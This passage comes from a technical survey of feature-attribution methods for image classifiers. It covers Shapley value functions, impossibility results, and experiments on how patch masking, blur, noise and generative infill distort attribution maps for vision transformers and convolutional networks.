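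Frye and colleagues also appeal to fairness but reach the opposite conclusion. One side asks whether the model uses a certain input, and the other asks whether its decisions reflect the information in that input, even if the model gets that information from other inputs. If a hospital's marker often appears with a disease on chest X-rays, a conditional method may highlight the marker even when the model uses only the lungs.

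The causal argument establishes that "what happens if we set these patches?" has a definite answer, but not that the answer is informative. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label any image with many black pixels "dog". This tendency is a causal fact about the classifier and can strongly affect the explanation for a picture of a dog, but it has little to do with how the classifier recognises dogs in photographs.

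Supporters of off-manifold scores also disagree with each other. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and we want to explain its output when both are 2. If the first feature is 2 in 10% of the data and the second in 50%, their marginal scores are 0.9 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the scores should be equal because the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues think the difference makes sense because the rarer value moves the output further from its average. Marginal replacement therefore gives an unusual patch more credit than a common one, even when the model weights them equally.

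### Loans, genes and linear models

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the scores should be marginal, which makes them true to the model. Conditional scores, which are true to the data, suit a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease, who wants to learn about nature rather than about one particular model. Chen and colleagues present this argument partly as an answer to Kumar and colleagues (2020), who saw the existence of two incompatible approaches as a fundamental problem for Shapley-based attribution.

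They ran an experiment for each case. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and let each applicant replace up to ten features with the average value, in order of the features' scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when someone sets the feature to the average.

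For the second case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They first fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. With this model, conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores were about as effective when they used a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

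By this standard, a heat map should normally be true to the model, and Chen and colleagues say the same about most uses of explainable AI. But their evidence comes from linear models, whose coefficients work the same way on unusual inputs as on ordinary ones. A vision transformer isn't guaranteed to behave this consistently, so the marginal function can be the right choice in principle and still produce scores that mostly reflect behaviour the model was never trained for.

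### Conditional values for photographs

The conditional function has a practical problem that is much worse for images than for tables. The obvious way to compute it is to average the model's outputs over all training examples that match the kept features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this gives every feature the same score if every feature value is unique in the data. Any single feature then identifies the example, so the first feature in an order gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders makes the scores equal.

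Two patches will almost never share all 768 colour values. If the average output is 0.05 and a training photograph has an output of 0.95, each of its 196 patches would get 0.90/196, or about 0.005, so the heat map would be flat. A new photograph would usually have no matches.

Conditional scores for images therefore require a second model, either to generate the missing patches or to predict the output without them. The scores also depend on how good that model is. Frye and colleagues did this for handwritten digits. Their conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly, while the marginal maps were faint and scattered. That makes the conditional maps more plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are more faithful.

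*Threading the Needle* and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* both look for a compromise between the two functions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead proposes using knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world. This suits medical records, where age affects blood pressure, but it probably adds little for patches, because one patch doesn't cause another. The dog causes both its face patch and its body patch, so changing one patch would leave the other unchanged, and the result would be the marginal function again.

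The field hasn't agreed on which function is the usual one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) says that most software uses the marginal version.

### What no additive score can reveal

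Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how the model responds to changes near the image. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method has Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, so its scores add up to the full output minus the baseline output. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores each feature using only that feature's function. Shapley values with the baseline or marginal function have both properties.

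A single feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of one patch, which is 0.8, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0.8) − f(0). Consider three models:

- The first outputs 0.9 for any brightness between 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.4 at the baseline. Its score is 0.5.
- The second rises from 0.8 to 1.0 over the same range, passing 0.9 in the middle, and also outputs 0.4 at the baseline. Its score is 0.5 too.
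- The third behaves like the first between 0.7 and 0.9 but outputs 0.9 at the baseline. Its score is 0.

Two models can therefore get the same score even if one doesn't react to small changes in the image and the other reacts strongly. Two models that behave identically near the image can also get different scores.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the inputs must vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the image, and the baseline must put some weight outside that neighbourhood. A black patch baseline usually does, and so does a training set with at least one example outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

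Under these assumptions, any test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. No test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing, such as by a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 for both. This limit applies to testing whether a model responds to a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

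Making the replacements realistic wouldn't remove this problem. In the example with one patch, the first two models would have the same score even if every brightness were common in the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs make such scores harder to trust, but completeness alone limits what they can show about behaviour near the image.

The theorem also has limits. It concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training may produce better-behaved ones. It doesn't cover the conditional function. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar problems there, but showing them would need a different proof. The theorem is also about small changes around the image, so it doesn't stop someone from finding out what the model outputs when a patch is black by blacking out the patch and running the model once.

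To see whether trained networks do better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested convolutional networks on three sets of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. Shapley values, LIME and three gradient-based methods performed close to chance. This is a weak test of patch attributions because one pixel rarely matters much, and because the Shapley software hid pixels in groups, so each pixel's score partly reflected its neighbours.

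Their alternative is to choose a specific question and answer it by running the model many times. For ten watermark pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that react to a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of values changed, so this approach can't cover every possible change to a patch with 768 values.

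### Theory from 2026

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and doesn't refer to sums. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models rank the same features differently. In the simple case of models 1 and 2, a faithful ranking puts A first for model 1 and B first for model 2. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, which is possible only if it leaves A and B tied, as conditional scores do.

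The paper includes computer-checked proofs, so errors in the deductions are unlikely. The check can't establish how often the property holds for vision transformers (ViTs), and the worked cases are tree ensembles and Lasso. If the property holds for ViTs, retraining one could move the highlighted area from one part of an object to another without reducing accuracy, and both maps could be correct.

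Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat black, blurred, average and inpainted replacements as different definitions of absence. Their method moves gradually from a reference image to the real one, rather than switching patches on and off, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. They prove that, once the path is fixed, only one rule for dividing the credit satisfies their axioms, so the main choice is which path to take.

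Zhang and colleagues choose the path using optimal transport, a theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. Here, the starting distribution is a simple one, such as random noise, and the target is the distribution of real images. This is a principled way to choose a path without depending on the classifier, though they don't claim that the path is better than every other. The classifier still receives unfamiliar inputs, because images along the path lie between the reference and the data. In the ideal case each path is a straight line, so one that starts from noise passes through blends of noise and photograph.

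### Why Shapley values need heavily masked images

The number of missing patches also affects how far an input is from the training data. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, 1/d. This is the weight of one subset, |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)!/d!, times the number of subsets of that size, (d − 1)!/(|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)!).

In an image of 196 patches, S can contain 0 to 195 of them, and each size gets 1/196 of the weight. More than a quarter of the image (at least 50 patches) is missing when S has 146 patches or fewer, which accounts for 147 of the 196 sizes, or 75% of the weight. Sizes with ten or fewer patches missing account for only about 5%.

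These are shares of the weight, not of the final score. If a model's output barely changes on heavily masked images, those terms add almost nothing to the score. Frye and colleagues found something similar for handwritten digits, where the marginal scores came mainly from subsets with most of the pixels visible, because the network made sensible predictions only on those. The heavily masked terms distort the score more when the output keeps changing because of the masking itself, for example when it drifts towards "crossword puzzle" as the number of black squares grows.

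Leave-one-out avoids nearly all of this, since 195 of the 196 patches stay in place, but it underrates redundant patches such as the dog's two ears. For example, a model that outputs 1 if A or B is bright and 0 otherwise agrees with models 1 and 2 on every real image. With dark replacements, leave-one-out gives both of this model's patches zero for the image (1,1), while their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

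Conditional replacement makes this worse. If B reveals what A was, removing A changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives zero to both patches for all of these models. Neighbouring patches in a photograph often reveal a lot about each other, so a good inpainting method could make most leave-one-out scores very small.

One compromise is to average only over images in which at most a quarter of the patches are missing. If the image had 194 other patches, all unused by the model that needs only A or B, then A and B would get about 0.12 each. These scores are better than zero, but they would add up to only about 0.25, even though A and B account for the whole output of 1.

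## Masking experiments: how predictions change when patches are removed

Researchers test how well a trained network handles partly masked photographs by masking thousands of them and comparing the predictions with those for the whole images. The first large study of this kind found vision transformers surprisingly robust. Later studies examined why, and whether the robustness extends to the probabilities used to compute attributions.

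### Black patches and accuracy

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out random patches in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They call this PatchDrop, although the transformer still processes all 196 patch tokens, including those for the black patches. With half the patches black, DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters, classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, classified 0.1% correctly, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

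Half of each picture was still visible, so it's hard to explain a score of 0.1% by lost content alone. Another of their experiments supports this. They shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 image. Two thirds of the new image is black, but the whole photograph is still visible at a lower resolution. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Missing content can't explain the difference, since both networks received the same images, though ResNet-50 may also be worse at recognising small objects.

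Masking can change the transformer's output even when accuracy stays high. With half the patches black, the accuracy of the larger DeiT-B fell only from 81.7% to 75.5%, but the correlation between its final class tokens for the whole and masked images was 0.77. With three quarters of the patches black, the correlation fell to 0.56. The corresponding correlations for ResNet-50's features were 0.13 and 0.07. Accuracy measures only whether the right class still has the highest score, while an attribution depends on how much that score changes.

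Naseer and colleagues also investigated why the models were robust. They shuffled the patches and found that DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, so they doubt that position embeddings explain the robustness. They credit attention, which concentrated on the visible patches in the later layers. Swin transformers were also more robust than ResNet-50. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but worse than even a small DeiT.

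Training is another possible explanation. DeiT models learn from heavily altered images, while ViT-L, a transformer with over 300 million parameters, had less of this training. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the black squares out of line with the transformer's patches, ViT-L's accuracy dropped noticeably. They suspected that its size or training caused the drop. The evidence is mixed, though, because ViT-L did better than the other models when the researchers blacked out individual pixels.

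### ResNet-50 and ViT-S on 10,000 images

Jain and colleagues eliminated most of this difference in training by training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size on ImageNet with the same light augmentation, though the two training schemes differed in other ways. They then removed 16 × 16 patches step by step from 10,000 validation images, painting them black for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for the ViT. They tested three removal orders (random, most salient first and least salient first) and used a ResNet-50's saliency map to rank the patches for both networks.

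On whole images, the ResNet and the ViT each predicted the 1,000 classes about equally often. As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the ViT's stayed close to uniform. This happened with every order of patch removal tested.

Another measure was how often removing patches changed the prediction for an individual image. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, which shouldn't happen if those patches matter little. The ViT kept most of its original predictions after large parts of the image were removed. The saliency map came from a ResNet, so the "least salient" patches may have mattered more to the ViT than their ranking implies, and the comparison probably doesn't favour the ViT.

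Some changes of prediction are reasonable. "Sea slug" is a sensible guess for a picture of a flatworm that has lost half its patches, and ViT-S made this guess for one masked version. When a prediction changed, Jain and colleagues measured how close the new class was to the old one using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. With a quarter of the image masked, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, while the ViT's were still related.

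The results were similar for a smaller pair of networks, for three other convolutional networks and for superpixels instead of squares. Filling patches with grey, a random colour or random noise caused much the same problems for the ResNet as black did. Blurring caused less drift, but it doesn't fully remove the content, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class in a completely blurred photograph. The effect was also smaller with very large patches, perhaps because a few big squares look less like a crossword.

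One test was closer to how an auditor might use removal. Both types of network were trained to list the objects in everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. The people were then removed from 21,634 images to check whether the other predicted objects stayed the same. The ViT's lists changed less than the other network's. This result is harder to interpret than the maze result, because a model that uses a rider to recognise a horse should change its prediction when the rider disappears. A stable list could mean that the removal worked well or that the model never used the person to recognise the other objects.

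As a control, Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions far less often than the original, which confirms that unfamiliarity with black patches had caused much of the change. The retrained ViT behaved much like the original ViT. They concluded that vision transformers need no retraining if the removed patches' tokens are dropped, so one can explain the original model instead of a retrained substitute.

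### LIME with eight colours

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects attributions. They ran LIME with 1,000 altered versions of each image, painting the hidden patches in one of eight colours. The colours were all the combinations of red, green and blue at zero or full strength, such as black, white and yellow. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k highest-scoring patches under each colour and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

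For comparison, two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average, which gives a similarity of roughly 0.05. The ResNet's explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones. Switching from black to yellow paint would produce a largely different list of important patches for the same model and photograph.

With token dropping, the ViT's explanations agreed perfectly across all eight runs because dropping a token doesn't require choosing a colour, so every run was the same calculation. Removing that arbitrary choice is useful, but the agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would also be perfectly consistent.

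Jain and colleagues' other test, a top-k ablation, is more informative about faithfulness. It removes the k highest-scoring patches and checks whether the prediction changes. They compared four sets of scores: the model's own LIME scores, those from a copy trained with a different random seed, those from the other architecture, and random scores. On the ResNet, removing the patches that LIME scored highest changed predictions about as often as removing random ones, whichever model the scores came from. Scores from a different explanation method, which learns a mask for each image, did no better than random either.

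The ViT's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own scores, followed by the scores of the copy with a different seed. Removing patches according to the ResNet's scores or random scores had little effect, as expected if the explanations were specific to the model. However, LIME computed the ViT's scores by dropping tokens, and the test dropped tokens too. The test confirms that LIME can predict the effect of dropping tokens, but any distortion caused by dropping them would appear in both the scores and the test.

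Retraining with missing patches also made the test work for the ResNet, whose own scores then outperformed the other three sets. So a convolutional network can give distinguishable explanations too, provided its training included the kind of masking that LIME uses.

### Separating the architecture from the removal method

In the main comparison, the ResNet gets black patches and the ViT gets dropped tokens, so either the architecture or the removal method could explain the difference. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues add a ViT-S with black patches. It showed much less bias than the ResNet on all three measures (the spread of classes, the changed predictions and the WordNet similarity), and dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

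The architecture therefore seems to matter even when the hidden patches are filled with the same color, and the removal method adds to the benefit. Heavy augmentation can't be the whole reason for the ViT's robustness, since these models were trained with only crops and flips. But a ResNet has no tokens to drop, so the experiment couldn't test a convolutional network that skips the hidden area. It's therefore unclear how much of the ResNet's failure comes from convolution and how much from the filled patches.

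Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, supply something close to the missing case. Their method, layer masking, makes a trained convolutional network process only the visible area and needs no retraining. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Set the masked cells to zero.
2. Fill a narrow strip of masked cells along the border with the average of their visible neighbours. The strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
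3. Apply the layer's filters as usual.
4. Update the mask so that an output cell counts as visible if any visible cell contributed to it.

Near the end of the network, a pooling layer averages only the visible cells, and the layers after it work as normal. Step 2 is necessary because many filters respond to edges, and a sudden change from picture to zeros looks like a strong edge. The strip continues the picture smoothly, so those filters don't respond there.

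With this method, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image's 16 × 16 patches removed. Naseer and colleagues had measured 0.1% for the same architecture with half the patches blacked out. This is the clearest evidence that the black fill, not the loss of content, caused the collapse in accuracy. The visible half held enough information for a convolutional network to classify most images.

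Balasubramanian and Feizi also report each method's accuracy averaged over the whole range from an intact image to a fully masked one:

| Order in which patches disappear | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Blacking out random patches lowers accuracy more than blacking out the most salient ones first. If lost content caused the drop, removing the salient patches first would do more damage. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze, whereas salient patches lie next to each other and form a single blob. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first lowers accuracy the most, as expected.

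They also tested layer masking without the smooth strip. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and all three orders, accuracy was 0.440 with grey paint, 0.450 with layer masking that used plain zeros at the border, and 0.560 with the full method. Nearly all the improvement over grey paint depended on the strip, which suggests that artificial edges cause much of the problem for convolutional networks. When black squares line up with a vision transformer's patches, no patch has such an edge inside it, which may be one reason the transformer tolerates paint better.

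Training also affects how well a model copes with missing patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images that included grey areas, and greying out patches harmed it far less. DeiT models were still more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 with layer masking, but they too had been trained on heavily altered images. Architecture, removal method and training all make a difference, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S to the transformer architecture.

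### The outline of the missing object

A mask can also reveal the object it hides, because a black area that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still has the shape of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect by comparing two masks of equal area. One covered the object exactly. They made the other by cutting the first into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner, which destroyed the outline. A network that scores higher with the exact mask than with the scrambled one is probably using the outline.

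Of the methods tested, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the precise mask and the highest with the scrambled one, so the network relied least on the outline. Black and grey paint left more of a clue for classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The colour could also mislead the network, which often predicted "black grouse" for a blacked-out prairie grouse.

Training on images with grey areas didn't fully solve this problem. The retrained ResNet-50 was about as accurate with grey paint as with layer masking, or more accurate, but it still seemed to use the outline of the painted area to recognise classes such as sunglasses.

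When tokens are dropped, the gaps between the remaining positions still outline the mask, though only to the nearest 16 pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore go too far in stating that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's shape.

Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 images, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 patches that LIME scored highest and measured the model's accuracy. Accuracy was 70% when LIME had used black paint, 61% with grey and 33% with layer masking, so layer masking was the best of the three at finding the patches that mattered. They removed the patches with grey paint, which should have favoured the grey scores. This makes the result more convincing than if they had computed and checked the scores in the same way.

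Scores from layer masking also overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier may really depend on the background.

### Probabilities on heavily masked images

Most of these measurements concern the top prediction. Covert and colleagues instead compared all the class probabilities before and after removing patches, because they needed a value function for their Shapley estimator. They used ViT-Base classifiers on three datasets: ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), MURA (bone and joint X-rays, normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds).

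They removed random patches in five ways without adapting the model:

- attention masking before the softmax
- attention masking after the softmax
- setting the input patches to zero
- setting the token embeddings to zero
- replacing patches with random ones from the dataset

They then fine-tuned the classifiers on images with missing patches and repeated the test for attention masking before the softmax and for zeroed patches.

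The Kullback–Leibler divergence was computed separately for each image, as the sum of p × log(p/q) over the classes, where p is the probability of a class for the full image and q its probability for the masked one. This measure can detect changes that leave the top class the same. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.95 on the full image. The divergence is about 0.02 if masking lowers this to 0.90, and about 0.41 if masking lowers it to 0.55. The prediction is still "abnormal" in both cases, so a count of changed predictions would include neither.

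Most methods did well with less than 25% of the patches missing, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. Beyond that, the predictions of the models without fine-tuning moved further and further from those for the full image. This also happened with attention masking, which for a standard ViT gives the same prediction as dropping the tokens. The fine-tuned models did best at every level of removal. It made little difference whether they used attention masking or zeroed patches, so the removal method seems to matter much less once a model has learned to handle missing patches.

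Some of the divergence is legitimate, because the prediction should change if the missing patches contained the evidence for it. Suppose two photographs have the same visible half, and the model's full-image probability of "dog" is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The best estimate from the visible half alone is 0.5, which gives a divergence of about 0.37 for each photograph. No removal method could have a lower average for this pair. The scores can therefore rank methods, but they don't measure how much of the divergence is bias.

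The measure also favours the fine-tuned models, because Covert and colleagues fine-tuned them to minimise this same divergence. It favours models closer to the conditional value function too, which some theorists reject as a standard for explanations. But Covert and colleagues also found that the models without fine-tuning lost accuracy on the true labels faster, which is harder to dismiss.

### How far transformers avoid the problem

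This last result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding that retraining barely changes a ViT. Some of the conflict is probably due to what the two studies measured, since a model can keep its top prediction while its probabilities shift, but the accuracy results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The training data also differed, as Jain and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, while Covert and colleagues adapted their classifiers to datasets of about 6,000 to 33,000 training images. A classifier fitted to a small dataset may well be more fragile when patches are missing. If so, the favourable ImageNet result is a poor guide to specialised models, such as those for medical images.

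The type of masking also matters. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) shows attention maps in which a ViT-B clearly ignores large objects that block the view, but ignores smaller ones less clearly. These maps are only illustrations, and attention is an incomplete guide to what a model uses. Still, random patch removal leaves many small gaps, so robustness to one large obstruction doesn't guarantee robustness to the masked images used to compute LIME explanations or Shapley values.

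The claim that transformers avoid missingness bias is therefore well supported for top predictions on ImageNet, particularly with token dropping, but not for probabilities when more than a quarter of the patches are missing. Leave-one-out with dropped tokens removes far fewer patches than that, but about 75% of the weight in a Shapley value falls on comparisons where more than a quarter are missing.

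Recent work often relies on the stronger claim. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens entirely does not cause missingness bias. *SpurLens* (2025) extends token dropping to models that combine images with text, including Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA 1.6. In Qwen2-VL, each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so removal is even coarser than in a standard ViT.

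*Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) also assumes that discarding tokens avoids the bias. Its method, Token Insight, tries removing each remaining token, permanently discards the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, and repeats. The first few steps stay within the range where Covert and colleagues found few problems. By the 50th step, a 196-patch image has lost about a quarter of its patches, and the later rankings depend increasingly on how the model reacts to images with many missing patches, which its training may never have included.

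## Comparison studies: how the replacement content changes the attribution map

Painting over patches, unlike dropping tokens, requires researchers to choose replacement content, and that choice can determine the result. When Jain and colleagues changed only the colour LIME used to fill removed patches, they got almost unrelated lists of important patches for the same ResNet-50. Other researchers have compared plain colours with blur, noise, pieces of other photographs and content from generative models. Most tested convolutional networks, so their results are only a rough guide to vision transformers.

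### Constant colours

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied integrated gradients, an attribution method that starts from a reference image, the baseline, and gradually turns it into the photograph. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the photograph, x′ the baseline and f the model's output for the class. The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the photograph at α = 1 and a blend of the two in between. At each step, the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to pixel i. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This method doesn't switch patches on and off, but its baseline does the same job as a replacement value.

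The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes the score zero for any pixel with the same colour as the baseline, however much the model depends on that pixel. A black baseline therefore gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a blood sugar level of zero gets no importance with a baseline of zero, even though it would be fatal.

A black baseline can also hide a shortcut. Sturmfels and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner is 255 × y/9, where y is the digit. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy and relied heavily on the corner. The corner is black in every picture of a 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline must give it a score of zero. A white baseline fails in the same way for a 9. When they used training images as baselines instead, the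 map highlighted the corner. Painting patches black has the same problem as a black baseline, because it doesn't change patches that are already black.

Black baselines also make the map depend heavily on very dark images. Sturmfels and colleagues tested Inception V4, a convolutional network, and plotted its output as the photograph brightened from black. The output for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so most of the score built up at small values of α. At α = 0.1, every pixel has a tenth of its normal brightness, and few training photographs are that dark.

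Giving each pixel the value furthest from its own avoids the blind spot by turning dark pixels white and light pixels black. But the result is a crude negative of the photograph that still shows the object's outline. Sturmfels and colleagues argue that such a baseline no longer represents missing information.

### Blur

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, recommended blur. Their method searches for a small area that lowers the class probability when blurred. As Covert and colleagues describe it, a mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a stronger blur. Blurring hides fine detail such as fur or lettering without adding flat squares, but it keeps coarse colour and shape.

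A blurred image can still contain enough information for a classifier. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and blurred each one entirely, with a radius of 10 pixels. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. A map based on blur assigns no importance to evidence that survives the blurring. If a network recognised lemons as yellow blobs, blurring a lemon would hardly change its output, and the map would miss what the network relied on.

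Blur breaks the formal requirement that the output not depend on hidden content. It also biases the attribution map towards areas with more visual detail. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a pixel similar to its neighbours barely changes when blurred, so it tends to get a low score even if the model uses it.

Blurring the photograph also moves content between a vision transformer's patches. With a blur radius of 10 pixels, about two thirds of the colour at the centre of a 16 × 16 patch comes from outside that patch. If the neighbouring patches are supposed to be hidden too, some of their colour still shows in that patch.

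### Noise and pieces of other photographs

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four replacements. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes with each replacement and counted how often Inception-v3, another convolutional network, still predicted the correct class.

| Content in place of the bird | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
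| Generated infill | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred birds are three times more recognisable than birds removed by infill, but greyed birds are only 1.5 times more recognisable. The paper's summary gives the factor as three for both.

Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but that doesn't make it the best replacement. Accuracy can fall because the bird is gone or because the noise pushes the network towards another class. Even an ideal replacement could leave accuracy above zero, since a network may reasonably predict "duck" from a pond.

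A noise baseline creates its own artefact in integrated gradients. Pixels whose random baseline value happens to be close to their value in the photograph get almost no attribution, which leaves specks in the map that reflect the random draw, not the model. If the noise is uniform over 256 brightness levels, about 4% of the baseline values fall within five levels of the original.

Pieces of other photographs look more natural than noise, but they can contain evidence for other classes. Replacing a dog's face with a car wheel removes the face and also adds evidence for "car". The edges of the pasted piece rarely match the surroundings, so the image as a whole is still unlike the training data.

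### Averages over many replacements

Averaging over many replacements reduces the effect of any single one. Sturmfels and colleagues tested this with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that draws its baselines at random from the training photographs. The method can assign importance to pixels of any colour, because even a black pixel differs from most of the pixels that replace it. However, the scores need more samples to stabilise.

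The individual inputs are still unnatural, even when the replacement content comes from real photographs. An image interpolated halfway between two photographs resembles a double exposure. With pasted patches, the output might be 0.9 when sky fills the gap and 0.1 when a wheel does. The average of 0.5 describes neither case, and averaging more samples only estimates it more precisely.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. One likely reason is that a patch of plain sky differs from whatever most other photographs show in that position. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then large, so even a weak response from the model can produce a noticeable score.

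According to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018), Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) treated one patch at a time as unobserved, averaged the model's output over possible contents given the surroundings, and measured the change. This is close to leave-one-out with conditional values, so it also underrates patches that their neighbours make predictable. Working through single patches is slow and can't measure how distant patches act together.

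Sturmfels and colleagues used a removal test on 1,000 correctly classified images to try to find the best baseline. For each baseline, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour or blurred them, and recorded how fast the output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. The ranking therefore depended partly on whether the test and the map used the same replacement.

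They also removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed about the same, and only slightly better than random maps, probably because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They did not name a best baseline.

### Generated infill

A generative model can fill a gap with content that matches the rest of the picture. Chang and colleagues built an attribution method on this idea:

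1. Give every pixel a probability of being removed, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw random masks from these probabilities and let the generative model fill the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images.
4. Adjust the probabilities to find the smallest visible region that keeps the class score high, and repeat.

Chang and colleagues compared six kinds of replacement content on a ResNet. Mean colour, blur and random colour ignored the surroundings. The other three used them: the average of the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window, a variational autoencoder, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to complete images. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, maps made with the GAN had the smallest share of their area outside the box around the object. Chang and colleagues treat this area as a measure of artefacts, which doesn't work for a classifier that relies on the background.

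They also removed pixels from 1,533 images in order of their attribution scores and filled the gaps with the same GAN. Following the GAN's maps lowered the class score with the fewest pixels removed, which is unsurprising because the test used the same GAN. The simple local average also beat the three replacements that ignore the surroundings, which is more informative. A local average smoothly continues nearby colours, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding artificial edges rather than from realistic content. Balasubramanian and Feizi's smooth border strip helped convolutional networks in a similar way.

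Infill can leak information in a different way, by restoring what someone removed. Chang and colleagues' method keeps the object and uses a generative model to fill in the background. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds with the infill model DeepFill, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. They therefore removed the object instead, which gave realistic backgrounds. However, when they covered part of a freight car, DeepFill still filled in the missing part.

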